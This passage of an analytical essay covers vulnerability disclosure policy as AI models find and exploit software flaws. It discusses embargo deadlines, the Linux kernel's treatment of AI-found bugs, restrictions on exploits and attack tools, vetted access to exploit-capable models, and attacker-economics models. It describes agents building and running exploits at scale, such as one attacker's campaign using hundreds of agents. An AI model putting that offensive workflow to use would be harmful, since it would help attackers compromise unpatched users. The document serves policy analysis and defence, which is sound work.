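React2Shell fits Google's view better, since working attack code was circulating before Davidson had published a full explanation. But much of the industry was already paying attention to React2Shell. When a flaw is obscure and its fix is one of hundreds that week, the write-up may be what draws an attacker's attention to it. The disagreement is over how much a write-up adds for someone who already has the patch, and that may well depend on how well known the flaw is.

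Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, starts from the same fact as Silvanovich but reaches a different conclusion. He wrote in May that if AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch, it matters more that everyone patches at the same moment, at least where the worry is opportunistic attackers with little skill. The first distributor to release a fix exposes the customers of all the others. This argument supports coordinating the release of fixes, whether or not details are held back afterwards.

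Google and Anthropic also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives serious flaws the shorter deadline. Google's Project Zero, which reports only flaws of substantial severity, uses one deadline for all of them, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely an attacker is to find it. That reasoning is correct but incomplete, because the harm matters too. A serious flaw is worse to leave unfixed and also worse to publish unfixed, so severity alone doesn't settle whether its deadline should be shorter or longer.

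Anthropic will negotiate a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines don't cover AI-found flaws that no human has reviewed, including those from its free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those flaws. That could be a large gap if most findings end up being reported without human review.

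A deadline also has to be credible. Anthropic had not disclosed some serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, although its own policy said it should have. It gave those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz notes that these flaws had already outlasted a limit three times as long. Perhaps the maintainers were overwhelmed, in which case a shorter deadline will mostly produce more unfixed flaws in public. Or perhaps they had noticed that Anthropic did not enforce the 90-day deadline. Anthropic promises to send a patch or a workaround where possible, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. These measures may help maintainers who are short of time more than the deadline does.

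### "Already publicly known"

Six months before these announcements, open-source maintainers were discussing whether to drop the delay altogether. They argued the question through April and May 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list, in the thread Stanley had started, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a large open-source cloud platform.

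Stanley's opening message raised two risks. The weaker one was that AI companies train on what their users type, so if a developer asked a chatbot for help with an embargoed flaw, the chatbot might later reveal it to another user. Colleagues told Stanley that new data took about six months to reach a model, while OpenStack's embargoes lasted 90 days at most. Greg Dahlman, another participant, noted that the open-source security lists allow only 14 days. An AI service can still leak a report in other ways, and Jacob Bachmeyer warned that services holding many reports of embargoed flaws would be an attractive target for criminals.

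The other risk was that someone else would find the same flaw by asking a model the same question. Bachmeyer concluded that flaws found with a language model "should be considered already publicly known". Maintainers had experience to support this. Clemens Lang of Red Hat was seeing independent groups report the same flaw within the embargo period, Greg Kroah-Hartman saw it happen in the Linux kernel within a few days, and Bagnall estimated that Samba received perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once. All of these duplicates came from people who reported what they found. A criminal who finds the same flaw can keep it secret, which was Bachmeyer's reason for assuming that attackers already know about it.

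Peter Gutmann, a cryptographer at the University of Auckland, found that Anthropic's Claude gave at least some different answers each time he repeated the same query. He wasn't sure whether that made things better or worse, since a second person is less certain to find the same flaw, but a patient attacker can keep asking. Tarreau shared the second concern, arguing that a determined researcher could run a small model several times and help it investigate further, and that larger models only reached the same results faster.

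Dahlman's best objection was that "found with AI" covers very different cases. One researcher pastes some code into a small model on a desktop computer, which plenty of people can repeat, while another spends tens of thousands of dollars on a large model, which few others will do. A rule that treats both finds as public gives up any secrecy the expensive one still had. The distinction is a good one, but it won't last long for any particular flaw because the price of the same search keeps falling.

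He also doubted that openness would speed up repairs, because AI had made flaws easier to find without making secure code equally easy to write, and each emergency pulls developers away from other work. Later in the thread, replying to someone else, Bachmeyer argued that keeping a secret also takes time, which can delay the patch. Both problems are real, and which is larger probably depends on the size of the project. OpenStack can draw on a broad community once a report is public, which was one of Stanley's reasons for considering openness.

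A one-person project has no such reserves. Lucas Holt, who works on the free operating system MidnightBSD, asked readers to imagine a maintainer with a day job who learns of a public flaw in the middle of a working day. He wrote that others *could* find a flaw in a small project with AI, "but that doesn't mean they are actually looking". He asked for a few days rather than 90, and for a proposed patch with the report. Stanley agreed, saying he had been thinking of large, popular projects. That concession considerably weakens the claim that AI-found flaws are public by nature, because how public a flaw is depends on how many people are searching that code.

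The strongest dissent came from ROI AI, a company that had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack. It considered publishing reports careless because doing so puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers, but it did not object to working on a fix in public without the sensitive details. After OpenStack published one of the company's reports, ROI AI wrote that it would not have reported the flaw if it had known the report would be published. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a machine built to promote a product. Whether or not he was right, coordinated disclosure depends on finders choosing to report. A finder who dislikes a project's rules can go elsewhere or say nothing, though one company's complaint is weak evidence that many would.

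Tarreau's compromise is to fix flaws in public with sparse notes. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, a project that packages thousands of programs for its users, complained that this hides security fixes from the people who have to pass them on. Packagers can't examine every change in every project, so without a warning they miss some of the security fixes. Kernel developers usually answer that everyone should install the newest version. That is sound advice for a laptop, but it is less practical for an organisation that tests each update before installing it on its servers.

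### The Linux kernel's rule

The kernel developers went furthest. On 6 May, Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. He called the "responsible disclosure" argument for private handling "complete and utter garbage" when the discovery is mostly automated, and thought that keeping bugs private only makes them harder to deal with. He also admitted that the state of his inbox might be influencing him, and the volume of reports may have influenced others too. According to Tom's Hardware, the kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day by March 2026.

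In *Documentation*, the mailing-list discussion of the change, Tarreau (2026) answered that Torvalds's claim was "only 99.9% true". He knew from his own bug-hunting that how a person works with the tool matters a lot and luck matters even more, so an occasional find really might be unique. But the list had recently received up to three reports of the same issue within two days. He wanted to allow for exceptions but couldn't find a way to word this, because most reporters believe they have done something exceptional. He left the exception out of the text he drafted two days later, which says that reporters "must treat it as public" even if they have valid reasons to think otherwise. The kernel's documentation maintainer accepted Tarreau's changes on 12 May.

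Peisach (2026), in the same *Documentation* discussion, objected that even if anyone could find a flaw, nobody may have found it yet. Finding it still means searching for "a needle in a haystack", and a public report reveals it to people who were never looking. He pointed to Dirty Frag, which got its own website before there was a patch. He also asked whether the rule could be temporary, reasoning that a body of code contains only so many bugs. Kroah-Hartman agreed with Torvalds about publishing reports but not about publishing everything, because "having a full reproducer in public is not good". The rule therefore keeps the code that triggers the bug private.

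Peisach is right that a flaw can be discoverable without being known. The kernel's position still holds, mainly because its developers merge fixes within days, which leaves attackers little time to exploit a publicly reported flaw. A project that needs two months for a fix would take a much larger risk by following the same rule.

Bugs found without AI can still get a short embargo. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, a reporter or an affected company can ask the developers to hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, but only for testing and coordinated rollout. This limit is not directly comparable with Project Zero's 90 days, because the kernel's clock starts once the fix is ready for release and the developers hold back the fix itself, whereas Project Zero counts from the report and holds back the details. The guidance depends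 on reporters saying truthfully how they found the bug. Anyone who wants the private route can simply not mention using AI, and maintainers have no reliable way to check.

Other projects agree with the diagnosis but have not adopted the rule. In May, developers of several programs that run the internet's address system warned their users about the flood of AI-found bugs. *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026) listed the risks of independent rediscovery and broken embargoes, and suggested that users might have to upgrade every two weeks. Fewer than one in ten of the reports to BIND, one of those programs, had led to a valid CVE. Yet according to ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), BIND's maintainers still develop fixes in a private repository and merge them into the public one just before release, so that nobody can read a fix before users can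 install it.

In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), Jeff Kaufman argues that AI is undermining both long embargoes and the kernel's quiet fixes. A second researcher reported the flaw behind Dirty Frag nine hours after Kim did, so a 90-day embargo would have been risky. Quiet fixes worked because nobody had time to read every change, but a model can easily read them all. Kaufman doesn't claim to have a solution but leans towards very short embargoes that get shorter over time. Since AI speeds up defenders too, a few days might now be enough for work that once took weeks.

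How short the delay can be depends on what happens after the fix. Bagnall knows engineers who seem to plan OpenStack upgrades full time, while their own workstations update the download tool curl automatically. He doubts that all these projects should have the same security process.

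## The case for restricting working exploits and attack tools

Even the Linux developers who now treat AI-found bugs as public ask reporters not to post the code that triggers them. Many security people would make that a general rule. They want descriptions of flaws to be public so that users can act on them, but would give working exploits and ready-made attack tools only to vetted people.

### Culp's "information anarchy"

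Scott Culp's *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) is the best-known statement of this view. Culp objected to publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws "without regard for how the information may be used". The five worms he listed used the same techniques as the published instructions, in some cases with the same file names and identical code. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, and it shows that the worms' writers used the published code, though not that they would have failed without it.

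Culp then answered three common defences of publication. He wrote that administrators can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that publication had not persuaded users to protect themselves, since few had installed the patches that vendors released long before the worms, in some cases a year before. Finally, he argued that vendors would stop talking openly about flaws if doing so always led to attacks.

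His strongest point is the one about unpatched users, because it describes what happened. The aspirin comparison fits most administrators, but not people who write detection rules or check that a patch works.

Culp still wanted researchers to say, once a patch was ready, which products had the flaw, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He also approved of testing tools that did no damage and that only a legitimate administrator could use. He asked for self-restraint rather than a law, and suggested that customers ask security consultants about their policies before hiring them. He conceded that clever criminals would still write worms, but hoped to make it harder for novices.

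Large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to a hostile account in The Register, *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes, and noted that the company had a security response centre but no "prevention center". That was a fair complaint about Microsoft's software, but it did not account for the identical code.

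### The dispute over free attack tools

Around 2019, defenders had much the same argument about offensive security tools, which are programs for red teams, the people an organisation hires to attack it as a test. Mimikatz, for example, extracts passwords from Windows, and Empire controls machines after a break-in. An exploit loses value as users install the fix, but tools like these mostly don't depend on a single flaw, so they can stay useful for years.

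Miessler's *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control* describes a Twitter exchange in which Richard Bejtlich, a critic of free attack tools, asked why people were updating Empire when they themselves expected attackers to keep using it. Amit Serper replied that red teams need such tools to convince defenders to take a threat seriously, and Miessler agreed.

Critics mainly argue that releasing a tool puts it in the hands of every attacker, which TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* calls the proliferation argument. There are few top-tier groups, and they don't attack everyone. But once a tester releases a new capability, even the lowest-level criminals have it, and organisations that elite groups would have ignored now face elite methods. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) reports a second complaint, that free tools save attackers time and money, even those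 who could have built the tools themselves.

Supporters of free tools point out that vetting buyers did not keep criminals from getting Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that red teams also use. According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), the seller verified its buyers and refused overseas customers, yet most of the Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet were running cracked copies. But this doesn't show how long criminals had to wait for a cracked copy, or how many attackers never got one. Legitimate red teams may also hide their servers better, which would inflate the share of cracked copies among visible servers.

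Some toolmakers compromise by publishing only some of their tools. Outflank says in *Powerful offensive security tools made by red teamers for red teams* that it shares some of its tools but considers others "too powerful for public release". The page advertises a commercial toolset, so the company also has a financial reason to withhold them.

### Why agents strengthen the argument

IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* revisits the dispute over publishing attack tools now that models are trained on them. But the argument for restriction is stronger for tools an agent can run than for text a model was trained on.

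A packaged exploit always left its user to pick a target, enter the settings, understand the error message when the attack failed and try something else. A Metasploit user had to do this for each attack, so the number of attacks depended on how many people had the skill and the time. An agent can do this work itself, so a packaged exploit now removes the last step that needed skill, and one copy can serve as many agents as the attacker can afford to run.

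An agent that has only a description of a vulnerability, or only the patch, must still build the exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs $500 in computing and one in five succeeds. Each criminal group would spend an average of $2,500 before its first attack, which would deter some hobbyists but no ransomware gang. At $5 per attempt, the cost would deter nobody. Each group also pays only once, because it can copy the exploit freely after building it.

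The case for restriction therefore depends on how much work an agent must do to turn a description into an exploit, which researchers can measure. It also depends on whether defenders can manage without the exploit. Many only need to know whether a machine is vulnerable, and they can often find out with a harmless test. But Culp's condition that only a legitimate administrator could use the test is hard to meet, since an attacker can use a remote test to find victims.

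Under this view, most of an agent-queryable database like Vulnify would stay open. An agent could still look up a flaw's affected versions, its severity and whether attackers are using it. It would need some proof of who is asking only to get from the record to a module it can run. That requirement would achieve little while anyone can download the same modules elsewhere, so the restriction would have to apply to the exploits as well as the index.

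### GitHub removes an exploit and rewrites its rules

Chinese state-linked hackers were already exploiting several flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software, when Microsoft released patches for them in early March 2021. A week later a researcher worked out the flaws from the patches and put a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the exploit down.

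GitHub said it removed the exploit because attackers were actively using the recently disclosed flaw it targeted. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reports that the researcher, Nguyen Jang, defended the release as a way to get organisations to patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, agreed that such code can give them the incentive they need. Other analysts replied that some small organisations lack the resources to patch quickly, even with that incentive. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should study exploits privately and publish defensive advice instead.

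Tenable objected in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers were breaking into Exchange servers worldwide. The company also thought it foolish to assume that nobody could still get a copy. Both points are reasonable, but the second weakens the first, because a defender who knew where to look could presumably get a copy too.

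Critics also suspected GitHub of protecting its owner. According to SecurityWeek, some experts replied that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' products. The suspicion was still damaging because users had no clear rule to check the decision against.

GitHub then proposed to ban exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". After a month of public comment, it adopted a much more permissive policy. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly allowed "dual-use" material, which helps both attackers and defenders, and gave users a right of appeal. GitHub also promised to assume that people posting such material meant well.

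Under its current policy, GitHub intervenes only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers use the platform itself to deliver an exploit or malware. It usually requires a login to view the material rather than deleting it, and makes the restriction temporary where possible. Nguyen's code would probably be allowed under these rules, because the earlier objection was to the flaw it targeted, not to attacks launched from GitHub.

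As an exception to its policy, GitHub does not treat the npm registry, from which programs install JavaScript packages automatically, as a place for research. The company thus already distinguishes between code that people study and code that machines fetch and run. An agent blurs that distinction because it can study and run the same file, and requiring a login will not stop an agent whose owner has an account.

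### Microsoft's advance warnings and China's reporting law

Microsoft has vetted security companies since 2008 through its Active Protections Program (MAPP). It tells them about flaws shortly before releasing its monthly patches so that they can have protections ready. Their customers benefit from these protections without seeing any exploit code.

Members of vulnerability-sharing groups have leaked what they received. eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* reports that a proof of concept for a critical Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese-language forum. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) identified the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech as the source of the leak, and Microsoft expelled the firm.

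In the Exchange case, Microsoft also suspected that some of its top-tier members had tipped off hackers, according to TechCentral, which cites people familiar with the investigation. Microsoft had told the whole tier about a critical flaw around 18 February 2021, nearly two weeks before the patch. If that suspicion was right, the vetted channel helped attackers before users had any fix, whereas Nguyen published after the patch was out.

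China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which came into force in September 2021, forbid anyone to publish or supply programs built to endanger networks by exploiting flaws. Researchers may not normally publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, or give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. These restrictions resemble Culp's proposal, but with legal force. The regulations also require makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually long before users have a fix. They therefore keep exploits from the public while giving early knowledge of flaws to a government that has its own hackers.

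Microsoft changed MAPP in 2025 after attackers broke into dozens of government agencies and companies through SharePoint, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Microsoft had investigated whether a MAPP leak led to the attacks. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the company limited access for members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* puts the number of Chinese members at about a dozen.

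Microsoft now gives members different levels of access depending on how much it trusts them. Companies under a mandatory reporting law get general information six hours before the patches and no proof-of-concept code. Other members can start with 24 hours' notice, and experienced members that share threat data can get five days. Members must write their own protections and report after each release on what they built. These reports give Microsoft evidence of how members use the information, which an initial identity check cannot provide.

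MAPP treats descriptions and exploits differently, as Culp wanted, based on a company's legal obligations rather than proof that it did anything wrong. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent leaks, but it is unfair to honest Chinese security firms and even more so to their customers, who run the same Microsoft software as everyone else and may get protection later.

### Restricting the models that write exploits

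AI companies have begun to vet people for access to the models themselves. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model could detect and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it tried. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

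Restricting access to a model that can write exploits has a practical advantage over withholding an exploit file. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut them off, while nobody can recall an exploit once people have downloaded it. But a vetted user can produce exploits for many flaws, including ones nobody has reported, so admitting one wrong person could do more damage than a leaked proof of concept. The advantage also lasts only until attackers can download an open-weight model of similar ability.

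### HAWK and the weaknesses nobody will name

Anthropic treated two of its own findings very differently in 2026. In July, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become a US standard. Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

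Anthropic released the full method with demonstration code. It had told HAWK's designers in June, and no real system was using HAWK. The code also had scientific value. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run such an attack against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Anthropic published a second result that day, on a reduced version of the AES cipher. That result had no such simple test, and two of Anthropic's researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

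The same announcement ended with the question of what researchers should do if a model found flaws with an immediate effect on real systems. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

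A third finding helps to explain the difference. *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic had openly published a quantum attack on mathematics behind two of those new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

| Finding | Do real systems use the algorithm? | Is the attack practical? | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | Only against the smallest version | The full method and demonstration code |
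| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, November | Yes, increasingly | No, it would need an enormous quantum computer | The mathematical findings |
| Unnamed algorithms, December | Yes | Unknown to outsiders | That weaknesses exist and how to respond |

Anthropic therefore published its findings when the algorithm was not in use, or when it was in use but nobody could carry out the attack. The December case also differs from an ordinary software flaw because no patch can repair the mathematics. Organisations have to replace the algorithm, which can take years, and a description of the weakness would help attackers throughout that time.

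The two companies withheld more than Culp had proposed, since he wanted users to know which products were affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes the result as an information vacuum. People speculated online that RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, on which much of the internet relies, was badly compromised or broken. The companies' best defence is that the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is affected. But naming the algorithm would help an organisation with hundreds of systems decide which to move first, though it would also show every other laboratory where to search.

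### Who vets, and who is left out

The companies that do the vetting have interests of their own. Microsoft owns GitHub, runs MAPP and sells the flawed software, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they control access to. The usual remedy is to publish the rules and allow appeals, as GitHub did in June 2021. That helps outsiders catch favouritism but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

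Vetting also tends to favour established companies. MAPP requires members to sell security products or services, and it excludes makers of penetration-testing tools and exploit frameworks, however legitimate their customers. Volunteer projects and schools cannot join, though most don't need to because they can get the protection through a product they already use. Independent researchers and newcomers have the most to lose. According to IBM's account, published tools give junior practitioners a clear way to learn, but learners rarely have the record that a vetting committee wants.

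The objection to state control is stronger now that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is involved. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who say the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work and a first look at any significant finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when". The NSA has the expertise, but it also breaks codes, so a first look would let it exploit a weakness before others could repair it. This is close to the complaint about China's reporting law. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the NSA's existing, largely hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how it handled this case. The findings may have to stay secret,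 but it is harder to justify keeping the rules secret too.

The best way to limit the harm to research is to be cautious about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, without slowing the discoveries themselves. Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, takes this position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Mathematicians elsewhere can make the same discoveries, and cryptography owes much of its strength to open attempts to break it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly warns that limits on finding flaws could leave users more exposed.

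Culp would not have objected to this, because he wanted to restrict attack instructions but not the search for flaws. The American measures already go further. According to Reuters' sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, which stops them from looking for new weaknesses as well as publishing them.

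## A simple model of when publication helps, and what automated attackers change

Schneier and Culp agreed that publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. They disagreed about which side gains more, and neither quantified the difference. Several scholars have since broken the question into quantities that are measurable in principle. Their models are crude, but they show which facts matter and why AI agents could shift the advantage toward either side.

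### Swire's two questions

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from two contradictory slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships." It sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
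| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The military case for secrecy applies to an army that can distinguish its own soldiers from the enemy's and order them to fix a weakness, so publishing the weakness would inform only the enemy. Disclosure does more good when there are many independent users, the friendly ones can't be reached separately, and nobody can order them to act. Log4Shell was such a case, since nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j.

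Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains why computers so often differ from military bases. A pit covered with leaves works well against the first intruder, but badly once intruders can come back, learn from each attempt and tell their friends. An attacker can easily do all of this with a popular program. If the designer booby-traps eleven of the twelve ways in, the attacker ruins a few copies of the program, finds the twelfth way and posts it online. Secrecy therefore protects mass-market software much less than it protects a base.

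The draft also gives a good argument for delaying publication. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers were "script kiddies" who followed instructions they did not understand. If a step failed, they were stuck, even where a skilled attacker might have solved the problem easily. So there was often time to write a patch before announcing the flaw. An AI agent that can work out why a step failed takes away much of that time.

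Adam Shostack, a security specialist, doubted that anyone could estimate how much attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he wrote that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions because they assume an attack will take weeks to work out. He also pointed out that attackers need only enough information, not all of it. Swire replied in a comment that, if so, there was less reason to withhold the rest. That is true once a disclosure has given attackers enough, but if they need only part of the information, the first hint is also more dangerous. Partial disclosure protects people less as agents get better at filling in the missing details.

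### Why a deadline can beat both extremes

Swire ranked the effects only as high or low. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) mathematically models the deadline for disclosing a flaw. In the model, a public-spirited body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing the deadline, decides when to release a patch. Without a deadline, the vendor typically takes longer than would be best for society.

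A shorter disclosure deadline makes the vendor hurry, but if the deadline passes before the patch is ready, attackers learn of a flaw that users can't yet fix. The best policy is therefore somewhere between permanent secrecy and instant disclosure, and sometimes the patch and the disclosure come out at the same time.

In one extension of the model, more time does not always produce a better patch, so a vendor's wish to improve the patch is not enough to justify a long deadline. In another, workarounds allow a shorter deadline because some users can protect themselves without the patch. But workarounds can also increase the total harm, because the users who have them make things worse for those who don't.

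*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents strain the assumptions behind this kind of delay. That does not settle whether the deadline should be shorter. If attackers find flaws sooner, each day of secrecy is riskier, but if they also exploit published flaws sooner, so is each day between publication and a late patch. Vendors were worried about the second risk when they asked Project Zero to phase in its shorter deadlines.

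### How many attacks to expect

The deadline model concentrates on the vendor. The most useful starting point for modeling attackers is a short calculation in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). It treats attackers as businesses that attack when they expect a profit.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of potential attackers |
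| m | Share of them who know of the flaw |
| κ | Number of attempts each can make |
| ρ | Gain from one successful attempt |
| n | Share of systems with the flaw |
| θ | Share of those systems whose users have patched them |
| c | Cost of one attempt |
| F(x) | Share of attackers who can get an exploit for less than x |

Suppose attackers pick systems at random. An attempt succeeds only if the system has the flaw and its user has not patched it, so the chance of success is n(1 − θ), where n is the share of systems with the flaw and θ is the share of those that are patched. If 20% of systems have the flaw and a quarter of those are patched, the chance is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%. Each attempt costs c and earns ρn(1 − θ) on average, where ρ is the gain from a success. If ρ is $100 and c is $5, the attacker makes an average profit of $10 per attempt.

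Since every attempt has the same expected profit, an attacker who makes one might as well make all κ of them. With κ = 100, the attacker clears $1,000 before paying for the exploit, and so attacks only if the exploit costs less than that. Some attackers can write one in an afternoon and others would have to buy it. The share who can get one cheaply enough is F(κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c)). Multiplying that share by the number of attackers who know of the flaw, and by the attempts each one makes, gives the total:

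attacks = N × m × κ × F(κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c))

The paper prints ρ where it would also multiply the cost of an attempt, but its own profit calculation gives this version. The number of successful attacks is the total multiplied by n(1 − θ).

Publication changes several of these quantities at once. It raises m, because more attackers hear of the flaw, and it raises F if it makes an exploit cheaper. It can also lower n, as users switch off the vulnerable feature, or raise θ, as they install a patch. The patch protects those who install it, but it can also alert attackers to the flaw and help them write an exploit. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang called theoretical models "inconclusive" for this reason and then counted attacks on decoy machines.

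Different kinds of published knowledge affect different parts of the formula. A CVE record mainly raises m and θ, because both sides learn from it that the flaw exists. A working exploit released after the record and the patch adds little to m and mostly raises F, so publishing it is justified only if it gets more people to patch or helps them defend themselves in some other way. A technique catalogue such as ATT&CK barely changes m for any particular flaw.

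Agents can raise m, F and κ before anyone publishes anything. They raise m by finding flaws or reading patches, F by writing exploits with little effort, and κ by letting one person run many agents. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of agents to develop, test and run exploits for newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut print-management software, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

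A larger κ also spreads the cost of the exploit over more attempts. The attacker in the earlier example cleared $10 per attempt over 100 attempts, so an exploit was worth up to $1,000. If agents cut the cost of an attempt from $5 to $0.05 and allow 10,000 attempts, the exploit is worth up to $149,500. Cheaper attempts also make patching a weaker deterrent. At $5 per attempt, attacks stop being profitable once 75% of vulnerable systems are patched, but at $0.05 they stay profitable until 99.75% are.

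### Costly exploits and cheap agents

An example with invented figures shows how publication can do harm in one setting and good in another. A vendor has released a fix, and users have installed it on 30% of vulnerable systems. A researcher is deciding whether to publish a full explanation with working code. There are 1,000 potential attackers, each able to make 100 attempts. F has a fixed value in each row, although in the full formula it would fall somewhat as more people patched and attacks became less profitable.

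| Setting | m | F | θ | Attacks | Successes | Successes if θ stays at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly exploits, unpublished | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 200 | 140n | 140n |
| Costly exploits, published | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 10,000n | 14,000n |
| Cheap agents, unpublished | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 36,000 | 25,200n | 25,200n |
| Cheap agents, published | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 47,500 | 23,750n | 33,250n |

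When exploits are hard to develop, only 2% of attackers have worked out the flaw from the fix without publication, and a tenth of those find an attack worthwhile. With publication, half of all attackers learn of the flaw and get exploit code. Attacks rise a hundredfold, which far outweighs the benefit of the extra patching. If one system in ten has the flaw, break-ins rise from 14 to 1,000.

When agents are cheap, 40% of attackers already know of the flaw and nearly all of them can exploit it. Publication still increases attacks by about a third, but more of them hit patched systems and fail, so successful attacks fall by about 6%.

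In this model, publication stops being harmful once agents make exploits easy to produce, but users are then much less safe. Even if the flaw is unpublished, they suffer 180 times as many break-ins as users did when exploits were hard to produce. A rise in attacks since agents arrived would therefore not show that publication had become more harmful, and evidence that publication now adds little harm would not show that users were safer.

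Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result from a model with a vendor, a hacker and users who differ in how much of a nuisance they find updates. Disclosure can be the best policy only when finding a zero-day costs the hacker little. As Landolt and colleagues summarise it, the hacker must also be likely to attack anyway, and enough users must still install the update.

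The worst case for openness is an agent that can repair and run somebody else's exploit code but can't work out the flaw or write an exploit itself. Publication then replaces the figures for costly exploits, with 200 attacks, with those for cheap agents, with 47,500. Successes rise from 140n to 23,750n, an increase more than twice the harm that publication did when attackers were human. The danger from publishing may therefore rise and then fall as agents improve, so a policy that suits one generation of models could be wrong for the next.

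In the cheap-agents case, the benefit depends entirely on publication raising θ, the patched share. If publication persuades nobody else to patch, break-ins rise by almost a third, from 25,200n to 33,250n. Publication reduces break-ins only if it shrinks the unpatched share by a larger factor than it increases attacks. To break even, θ has to rise from 0.3 to about 0.47 with cheap agents. With costly exploits, it would have to reach 0.993, which publicity will not achieve.

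The same rule applies when exploit code is published last. Suppose the record and the fix are already public, half of attackers know of the flaw, and half of vulnerable systems are patched. If publishing the code then raises F from 0.4 to 0.95, attacks grow about 2.4 times. Users would have to cut the unpatched share from 50% to 21% to keep attacks from increasing. If F was already 0.9, cutting the share to a little over 47% would be enough.

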